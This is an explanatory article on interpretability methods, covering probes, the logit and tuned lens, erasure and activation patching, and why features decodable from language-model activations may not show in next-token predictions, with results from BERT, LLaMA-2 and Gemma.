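# Why probes can read features in a language model that its next-token prediction does not show

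## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Probing, which came into wide use in the mid-2010s, is a way of studying what the network computes before it makes that prediction. Researchers run many texts through the model, record its internal vectors at a middle layer, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from those vectors. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a sentence. Probes often reach high accuracy, but the model's next-token prediction may not show the property, because it spreads probability over thousands of tokens or favours a wrong one.

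Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'." Half of the statements gave the right translation and half gave a random wrong one. They ran the statements through models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family and took the internal vector at the closing full stop, using layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Linear probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements as true or false.

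The word after that full stop is much harder to call. Almost anything can open the next sentence, and the text may also stop or start a new paragraph. Sentence boundaries are hard places to predict from in general. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through the model Qwen3-4B and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the word that actually came. It peaked immediately after the boundary. (That is a different model reading different texts, so it supports the general point and gives no figure for the *carne* sentence.)

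A probe can read one property almost perfectly from a middle layer while the model's next-token prediction remains highly uncertain. This can seem paradoxical because so much internal information might be expected to make the prediction more certain. Defining the terms precisely resolves most of the paradox but not all of it, and the resolved and unresolved parts are easy to confuse.

### From the residual stream to a prediction

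Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. The running sum is the residual stream, which at any layer equals the token's input embedding plus everything the layers so far have written (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it, which is one reason a probe can find information that no later computation reads.

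Attention at each position can read only from that position and earlier ones. The vector at a full stop's position can therefore affect the model's output in two ways. It passes through the remaining layers at its own position and produces the prediction of the next token. Attention at later positions can also copy information from it, layer by layer, so it can affect words that come much later. The entropy of that next-token prediction reflects only the first effect.

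After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Google's Gemma-3-27B, a model examined in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), has 62 layers, vectors of 5,376 numbers and a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens.

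Next-token entropy measures how widely the resulting distribution spreads:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, 1 bit when two tokens share it equally, and 10 bits when 1,024 tokens do. With Gemma's vocabulary it can reach about 18 bits. Entropy is also the expected surprisal if the next token follows the model's distribution. High entropy means low confidence, which is often correct. For example, a good model should have high entropy after a full stop.

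### What a probe measures

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, w·h + b, and converts the result into a probability for each class. The model stays fixed. The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which looks for the best separation between the classes. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method, in which the direction w is the difference between the average vector for true statements and the average vector for false ones. On the larger models, this classified about as well as logistic regression.

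Information is decodable when a stated probe recovers it better than a stated baseline, such as the same probe trained on random labels. Decodability is a weak claim about the model, because a probe may succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property, and later layers may never use what it detects (Barez et al.).

The first worry is serious for the truth probe. True sentences tend to be probable, so a "truth" direction might only record how expected the text was. The correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.95 for the Spanish statements but −0.89 for their negations ("does not mean"). Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a test. They trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text, and these did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge. The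 models must therefore encode something about truth beyond plausibility, although the statements were so simple that being true remains hard to separate from being commonly believed.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how large a part a property plays in the vector. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe of the speech model wav2vec2-base identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. *Beyond Decodability* argues that these scores don't measure contribution on a common scale, so the difference between them doesn't show that the vectors represent speakers more strongly than sounds.

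### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labels for some chosen property. A lens needs none, because it converts a middle-layer vector into a next-token distribution. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Write h for the vector at a middle layer and U for the unembedding. The model's real logits are

U · norm(h + everything the later layers add)

and the logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

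logit lens(h) = U · norm(h)

It gives the prediction that would result if the model stopped there. The trouble is that the unembedding expects vectors in the form that the last layer produces, and middle-layer vectors may have a quite different organisation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore added a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

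tuned lens(h) = U · norm(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the difference between the lens's distribution and the model's final one, using a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The correction can matter a good deal. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain logit lens favoured some tokens so strongly that, in most layers, its average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's.

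A tuned lens is trained to match the final next-token distribution, so its training does not reward registering whether *carne* means meat unless that alters the next word. Even a lens that matches that distribution perfectly can fail to show a property that a probe easily reads from the same vector.

### Two gaps that look alike

A middle-layer probe and a lens at the same layer read the same vector, but they can disagree without any loss of information. Suppose the vector has only two entries, where the first is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second determines the next word. The unembedding gives weight only to the second entry. A probe on the first entry is then always right, while the lens returns the same distribution whether the statement is true or false. If a later layer computes something from the first entry and adds it to the second, the lens's output will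 change from that layer on.

In a real model, the separation is a matter of degree. If we ignore normalisation, moving the vector a distance α along the probe's direction w shifts the logits by α·U·w. When that shift is small, or nearly the same for every token, the probabilities hardly change. The model does not output what a lens shows at layer 15, because 25 more layers process the vector first. A mismatch between lens and probe at that layer therefore does not by itself establish anything about the model's behaviour.

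The other comparison is between the probe and the model's final output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the gap between them on yes/no questions about causal direction by subtracting the accuracy of the model's own answers from the probe's accuracy on the same items. It counts an answer as encoded only if the probe's readout also reverses on a near-identical item with the opposite answer, and if a sham direction and a random one both stay at chance. A large positive gap under those conditions does need an explanation, because the prompt asked for the same property that the probe recovers.

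Many words could follow the full stop after "meat", and the model hasn't been prompted to judge whether the statement is true, so it isn't puzzling that its next-word prediction there doesn't show truth. Marks and Tegmark tested the model's judgment directly by giving it a few labelled examples and having it label the next statement TRUE or FALSE. They found its answers a "surprisingly weak baseline" compared with the probes. This gap is puzzling, and it would be a mistake to cite one case as evidence for the other.

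### How much a feature can narrow the next word

There is also a strict limit on how much a single feature could do for next-token entropy, even in a model that made full use of it. Let X be the next token and F the feature. The mutual information between them is the average drop in the entropy of X that comes from learning F:

I(X;F) = H(X) − H(X|F)

Here H(X|F) stands for the entropy that remains, averaged over the values of F. Now the joint entropy of X and F splits in two ways, depending on which variable comes first:

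H(X,F) = H(X) + H(F|X) = H(F) + H(X|F)

Rearranging gives H(X) − H(X|F) = H(F) − H(F|X). The last term cannot be negative, so

I(X;F) ≤ H(F)

A binary feature has an entropy of at most 1 bit, which it reaches when its two values are equally common. Knowing the feature can therefore lower average next-token entropy by at most 1 bit.

Suppose that 1,024 next tokens are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 10 bits. A binary feature, whether the preceding statement is true, divides them into 512 that can follow only a true statement and 512 that can follow only a false one. A model that uses this feature fully is left with 512 equally likely tokens and an entropy of 9 bits. Each remaining token's probability rises from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. Someone looking only at the output would still call the distribution flat, even though the probe reads the feature perfectly. Singling out one token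 would take ten independent features of this kind.

Most features have a smaller effect. If truth only makes one half three times as likely as the other, the saving falls to 0.19 bits.

| Feature | Entropy of the feature | Next-token entropy without it | With it, on average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, halves the continuations | 1 bit | 10 bits | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Balanced, tilts the halves three to one | 1 bit | 10 bits | 9.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
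| Present once in 100 texts, then fixes the next token | 0.08 bits | 9.98 bits | 9.90 bits | 0.08 bits |

The limit applies to the average over all texts, and a single prompt can exceed it by a wide margin. In the last row, for example, entropy drops from nearly 10 bits to zero on the rare text where the feature is present.

F is computed from the text, so a predictor that had already extracted everything from the text would gain nothing by learning F. The sensible comparison is therefore between a prediction from R, the rest of what the model has computed, and a prediction from R and F together. The same algebra gives I(X;F|R) ≤ H(F|R) ≤ H(F), so the gain is still at most H(F). This limit applies only to predictors whose probabilities are accurate. An experimenter who alters a feature inside a real model may see entropy rise or fall by several bits, because the altered model may no longer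 be calibrated.

This also shows why "95% accurate" does not contradict "9 bits of entropy". On two balanced classes, guessing scores 50%, and a probe that is right 95% of the time has recovered at least 0.71 of the 1 bit available. Next-token entropy can be as high as 18 bits for a vocabulary the size of Gemma's. Knowing the class may contribute only a fraction of a bit, or nothing, to predicting the next token.

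### Removing, swapping and adding

We can't determine from this arithmetic whether a model uses what a probe finds. A model uses a piece of information when removing or replacing it inside the model changes an output, and anyone claiming that a model uses it has to specify the output and the token position. Researchers test for use with three kinds of intervention.

Erasure removes the directions that let a probe recover the property. For one direction w, the new vector is h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w, which has no component along w. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) erased a direction that separates positive from negative words. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from erasing the direction at commas alone. Commas have no sentiment of their own, but the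 model had apparently stored the sentiment of the preceding clause there. A null result from erasure is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark took the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its vectors one at a time with those from a run on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Some replacements pushed the answer towards TRUE, including those above the end of the statement and its full stop. Patching can also show how little can be concluded from a lens reading. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third for a layer-20 vector above the word "Tower". Copying that vector into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum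 stands changes the model's prediction from Rome to Paris.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream vector h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark added their truth directions to the vectors at the end of false Spanish statements. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called the statement TRUE as confidently as it did a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-averages direction scored 0.85 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.33, though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. One weakness of steering is that a large enough α can move the vector outside the range that occurs in the model's normal operation.

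For the opening example, these results show that the truth feature a probe reads at the full stop affects the label that follows "This statement is:" several tokens later. The feature could still have almost no effect on the word right after the full stop.

### Rival explanations

When a probe succeeds and the next-token distribution does not reflect it, at least seven explanations are available.

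- The feature does not settle the next word, because many continuations fit either of its values.
- The feature is not yet in output form, and later layers still have to convert it into a change in the logits.
- It serves later tokens: the model computes it at one position because later positions will need it, which researchers call pre-caching.
- The model holds it for use on demand and draws on it only when the prompt calls for it.
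- It is relevant to the answer, but the model does not route it to the output, as may be the case in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), where a final-layer probe often recovers the right value on trials that the model gets wrong.
- Later layers override it by writing against the token it supports.
- It is a by-product of some other computation with no role of its own, or an artefact that the probe has assembled from correlated traces.

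Several of these can be true at once. The truth of the *carne* sentence fits the first and the fourth, and perhaps the third. A probe alone also cannot distinguish between them, as Ma and Rui's work on rhyme shows. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and trained probes on the vector at the line break to predict the rhyme word that would end the second line, on average eight tokens ahead. The probes did well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions based on word frequencies.

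The three models responded differently to patching. Ma and Rui replaced the line-break vector with one from a run whose first line ended in a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, though the 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. They did switch when the vector at the rhyme word was replaced, so they took the rhyme from "fright" rather than from the copy at the line break. The same kind of probe result thus reflects information that Gemma uses for later tokens, but what looks like a by-product of attention in the other two models. Ma and Rui caution that even in Gemma, the line-break vector might influence the output only when an experimenter inserts one from another run.

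Evidence from an older Gemma model hints that this doubt can be answered. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) examines the components that a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the residual stream into many rarely active parts) finds in Gemma 2 9B. One component is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, and it is inactive at the line break after the second, where no rhyme is due. We would expect this pattern from a feature kept for later use, but activity alone is only a correlation.

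A probe can use parts of the vector that the model ignores, so whether its result is an artefact has to be tested separately. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The components that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting components that both the probe and the model used reversed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Deleting an equal number that only the probe used reversed it in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for components chosen at random. These deletions mainly disturbed the probe's reading. A good part of the probe's accuracy therefore had little to do with how the model produced its answers.

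## Erasing grammatical information from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, introduced the erasure test and applied it to BERT, a transformer from Google. In training, a mask token replaces some of the words in a text, and BERT learns to fill them in from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Its output at each position is a distribution over words for that position. The results therefore apply to next-token prediction only by analogy.

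Elazar and colleagues ran the test in two settings. When the word stays visible in the input, BERT reproduces it about 94% of the time. When a mask hides the word, BERT guesses it correctly 57% of the time.

### The procedure and its results

They chose six grammatical properties and took the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for each word. A method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) then removes one property at a time:

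1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per class.
2. Project every vector onto the space where this probe reads nothing: h′ = h − W⁺W h, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. This is the single-direction formula extended to several directions at once.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. If it still beats the strategy of always guessing the commonest class by more than one point, go back to step 2.

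Finally, the experimenter feeds the projected vectors into BERT's word-prediction layer and counts how many words it still predicts correctly. No attention layer follows the erasure, so the test can't detect whether BERT would have used the erased information at other positions.

Each round can remove as many directions as the property has classes. Dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, have 41 classes and took 18 rounds, or up to 738 directions out of 768. Any cut of that size could wreck the model. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a control that removes the same number of random directions. They count a fall in accuracy as evidence of use only if it is larger than the fall in this control. With the words visible, the percentages were:

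| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest class | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
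| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Subtracting accuracy after erasure from accuracy before it gives falls of 87.1 points for dependency labels, 81.8 for fine part of speech, 32.2 for coarse part of speech and 10.9 for named entities. (The paper's text gives the first and last as 87.0 and 10.8.) Erasing fine part of speech lowers accuracy by 44 points more than the control, which removes random directions, but erasing dependency labels lowers it by only 5 points more. With the words masked, the dependency run removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the vector has, and both erasure and random removal left accuracy at 4.67%. The dependency result is therefore the study's weakest evidence that BERT uses the erased information, even though it shows the largest fall.

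Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used. A probe finds them with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing them made word prediction very slightly better. That result holds only for the last layer and for visible words. When the words were masked, erasing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with less than half a point for random removal, and erasing them at the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may use phrase structure in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one.

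The masked results for coarse part of speech also show when a readable property can determine the predicted word. Erasing part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. English has few determiners, so knowing that a word is a determiner almost identifies it, while knowing that a word is a noun leaves thousands of possibilities. Among the changed predictions, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say".

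### Whether the probe has only memorised words

A high probe score needs checking, because a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a score could come from this. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

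They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on labelling parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

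Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. Elazar and colleagues declined to use the task as a control for erasure because erasing the directions that solve it removes the identity of words, which BERT needs to predict them.

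Researchers still use selectivity, although it doesn't measure whether a model uses a property. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, which, unlike BERT, predict the next token. At each of 19 checkpoints, they computed the share of the next-token loss gradient that lay within the probe's directions. They compared that share with what a random subspace of the same size would capture, then subtracted the same measure for a control task. For most of the grammatical and semantic categories, this sensitivity peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run and then declined, though it stayed above zero. Probe performance usually kept rising. A property can evidently become easier to read while the loss becomes less sensitive to it.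 This method doesn't replace erasure, though, because a gradient only measures the response to very small changes.

### Properties that the task does not need

Even a probe that has memorised nothing may find information that the model did not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the encoders for tense on other sentences, where it varied.

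Removing any use for tense from the training of one recurrent encoder made almost no difference to how well a probe could read it. Probe accuracy was 82.8% when the encoder was trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, with chance at 50%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. Ravichander and colleagues had started from embeddings trained on other text. When they started from random ones instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to around 63%, and was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The letter "c" appeared at random later in half of the strings and had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller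 networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

These encoders were far simpler than BERT, so the numbers don't transfer to it, but the argument still applies. A language model also starts each computation from embeddings full of information, and the residual stream carries that information forward by default. Ravichander and colleagues suggested that suppressing a property could at least show that a model doesn't need it, if task accuracy doesn't drop, though this inference has a weakness too.

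### How a null result can be false

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, explain the weakness with a model that holds the same information twice. Let the property y be +1 or −1, and let the vector be

h = (y, y)

Suppose the later layers read only the first entry. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only the second and is always right. An experimenter who uses this probe to reverse the property changes only the second entry and gets (y, −y). The probe's answer flips, but the model's output stays the same, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model doesn't use y. Erasing the probe's direction gives (y, 0) and leads to the same mistake.

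Their remedy is a dropout probe, which is trained with random entries of the vector set to zero. The probe can no longer rely on one copy, so it puts weight on both, for example (½, ½). Reversing the property now gives (−y, −y), and the model's output changes too.

BERT seems to hold such copies. Tucker and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's fourth-layer vectors carry about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The first half of the vector carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the whole should have carried about 4.8. The estimates are lower bounds, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without much duplication.

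The new probes also overturned an earlier null result, that a version of BERT trained to answer questions did not seem to use its representation of sentence structure. Tucker and colleagues gave this model ambiguous texts such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" and edited its vectors towards one reading or the other. When they used dropout probes, its answers shifted towards the one that fit the chosen reading. Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect. They answered "entailment" to every ambiguous prompt, so they may have ignored sentence structure, or they may have favoured that answer too strongly for the edits to change it.

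INLP handles the two-copy example by repeating the projection. The first projection leaves (y, 0), the next probe finds the remaining copy, and the second projection removes it. Experimenters who erase only one direction can miss that remaining copy. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. On that task and one other, erasing the probe's single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would ordinarily count as a null result. But a new probe trained on the altered vectors read the property as well as before. When Jiang repeated the erasure as INLP does, nine of ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Erasing random subspaces of the same size caused a loss of at most 4%.

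Repeated erasure can miss nonlinearly encoded information because it stops when linear probes fail. Suppose h = (a, b), where a and b are independently +1 or −1, and the property is their product, ab. Logistic regression can't predict ab from h, so the procedure erases nothing, but an MLP can still compute ab. This might explain one of Jiang's runs, in which removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but the model still solved the task.

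Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes erasing a measure of spatial extent from a model's first block. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in that measure before the erasure and none after it, but one attention step later the measure was nearly as readable as before. In BERT, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from each of the first seven layers, one at a time, with the words visible. Probes on the following layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

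A null result can be correct about one output but misleading about the computation behind it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, but erasing it did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. However, further interventions suggested that the decodable directions help attention find the matching bracket.

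### How a fall in accuracy can be false

The opposite mistake arises when erasure damages something other than its target. Suppose that a vector has one entry g for a grammatical property and another, m, that determines the predicted word. The two are correlated in the training texts, so a probe for g settles on the direction (0.8, 0.6). Erasing this direction changes the second entry from m to

0.64m − 0.48g

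With g = 1 and m = 0.5, the entry goes from 0.5 to −0.16. A model that reads only the sign of m now gives the opposite answer, though it never used g.

To check for this, Elazar and colleagues ran a second control in which they attached the correct labels to the erased vectors and retrained the word-prediction layer. If erasure had removed only the labels, accuracy should have recovered. It recovered to 93% for fine part of speech and 97% for coarse, but only to 74% for dependency labels, so erasing dependency labels had evidently destroyed other information as well.

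*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that INLP needed more rounds than in 2020. For both dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions now hurt BERT more than erasing the property did. By the original criterion, INLP therefore gave no evidence that BERT uses either property.

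They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes, for each class, the direction between that class's average vector and the average of all the others. In the two-copy example these averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a single projection removes both copies. LEACE also works from the labels, and it comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. For dependency labels, either method takes out 41 directions, where INLP took 779. With the words visible, accuracy fell by the following numbers of points:

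| Property | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 85.4 | 89.5 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Fine part of speech | 79.5 | 89.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 0.1 |
| Coarse part of speech | 21.2 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The better methods again support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. The order of the effects also changes, with fine part of speech now clearly causing the largest drop. LEACE gave the same order when the words were masked, with accuracy falling from 57% to 38% for fine part of speech, 48% for dependency labels and 50% for coarse part of speech.

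These smaller figures come from a single run, and the random control is too lenient because it removes the same number of directions as erasure but changes the vectors less. In the masked dependency test, the erased vectors had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.81 with mean projection and 0.89 with LEACE, compared with 0.97 after random removal. Some of erasure's extra effect on predictions may therefore come from general disturbance. Jiang addressed this by choosing random directions along which the vectors varied about as much as they did along the probe's directions. Removing these matched directions still had almost no effect on predictions in those small models, but the same may not hold for BERT.

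Switching a property to its opposite value may work better than removing it. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) had BERT choose verbs for sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" and intervened on whether the subject was singular or plural. They used separately trained probes to score each intervention from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully it changed its target, and selectivity, which is how well it preserved another property, here whether the nearby noun "keys" was singular or plural. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different quantity.) At the last layer, INLP, which removes the property, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of probes to shift a vector to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72, and under most settings it made BERT choose the wrong verb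 form almost every time.

The low completeness score for INLP may partly reflect the measuring probes, which were never trained on vectors without grammatical number. BERT wasn't trained on such vectors either. Every English subject in the test is singular or plural, so erasing number can produce a vector that no sentence would produce. Changing singular to plural, by contrast, corresponds to an ordinary change in the text, such as replacing "boy" with "boys".

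## Translation prompts in Llama 2 and the layers before a word is chosen

The main BERT experiments edited vectors just before the model turned them into words. In the middle of a deep model, a lens may show almost nothing because later layers still have to convert the information into logits. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to every layer of Meta's Llama 2 models, including these middle layers. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data, and they wanted to know whether the models go through English when they work in other languages.

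The experiment required prompts with one obvious next word in one identifiable language. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花 ("flower"). The Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so the lens gives the probability of both versions directly. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. The next word in these prompts is nearly certain, so high entropy on the lens can't come from there being several plausible continuations, as it could after the full stop in the *carne* example, where high entropy was the right prediction.

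On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one received noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, whatever the size of the model. The lens distribution had an entropy of about 14 bits, as if it were spread evenly over 16,000 tokens. The maximum for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens is just under 15. Around the middle layer the English word rose sharply and entropy collapsed, and the Chinese word took over only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the translation task went through three phases:

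| Layers | Lens entropy | Token energy | Leading version of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Mistral-7B behaved the same way, and so did Llama 2 with German, French and Russian as the output language. The exception was the repetition of Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose along with that of the English word, or faster.

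### How much of a vector the unembedding reads

Token energy is a measure that Wendler and colleagues introduced for how far a vector lies in directions that affect the logits. Write u_t for the unembedding's row for token t. Then

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s, t)

The denominator sets the scale, so that the rows themselves have an average E² of 1.

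In a toy model with four tokens whose unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), the third entry of a vector has no effect on any logit. The vector (0, 0, 1) therefore has a token energy of 0%, and the logit lens returns a uniform distribution for it, whatever information that entry holds. The vector (1, 0, 0) has an energy of 100%. The vector (0.2, 0, 0.98) has an energy of 20%, as in most of Llama 2's layers, and 96% of its squared length is in the third entry. In the real model the rows span the whole space, so every direction affects the logits, but many have very little effect.

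Wendler and colleagues attribute the flat early distributions to this near-orthogonality. That can't be the whole explanation, because token energy is just as low in layers 41–70, where the lens is confident. The direction of the small visible part matters too, and the softmax exaggerates small differences in it. After normalisation, a vector in the 70-billion-parameter model has a length of about 90, and the rows have an average length of 1.52, so a token's logit is roughly 138 times its cosine with the vector. Suppose that one token has a positive cosine and the other 31,999 have a cosine of zero:

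| Cosine with the leading token | Its logit | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 3% | 14.7 bits |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 97% | 0.7 bits |

Doubling a small component takes the distribution from nearly uniform to nearly certain. A sharp fall in lens entropy therefore doesn't have to mean that information suddenly arrived, and a distribution with 14.7 bits of entropy can already give the right word the highest probability.

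Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as representing a concept in a form shared across languages. In their view, the training data puts this form closer to the English word's row than to the Chinese word's, and the last layers convert it into the language the prompt requires. The lens alone can't confirm this, because it would give the same reading if the model translated into English first. It also can't show whether the first forty layers contain the concept in a form it can't read or don't contain it at all.

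### Moving a word or a language between prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested both points with activation patching in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt was for translating a German word, such as the word for "book", into Italian. The other was for translating a French word, such as the word for "lemon", into Chinese. They copied the vector at the final quotation mark from the Italian prompt into the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time. In a second version, they copied the vectors at the last token of the German word to the last token of the French word, from a chosen layer upwards. Each version used 200 pairs of prompts.

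| Where the copied vector goes | Layer, or first layer, of copying | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|
| Final quotation mark | 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese (no change) |
| Final quotation mark | 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| Final quotation mark | 17–31 | "book" in Italian |
| Word for translation | 0–15 | "book" in Chinese |
| Word for translation | 16–31 | "lemon" in Chinese (no change) |

The vector at the quotation mark contains the output language by about layer 12 and the concept by about layer 16. When Wendler and colleagues read the same model with the logit lens, neither version of the answer had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Yet copying a vector from one of layers 12 to 15 changes the language of the next word, so the vector contains information that the model uses to predict the next token before the lens shows an answer.

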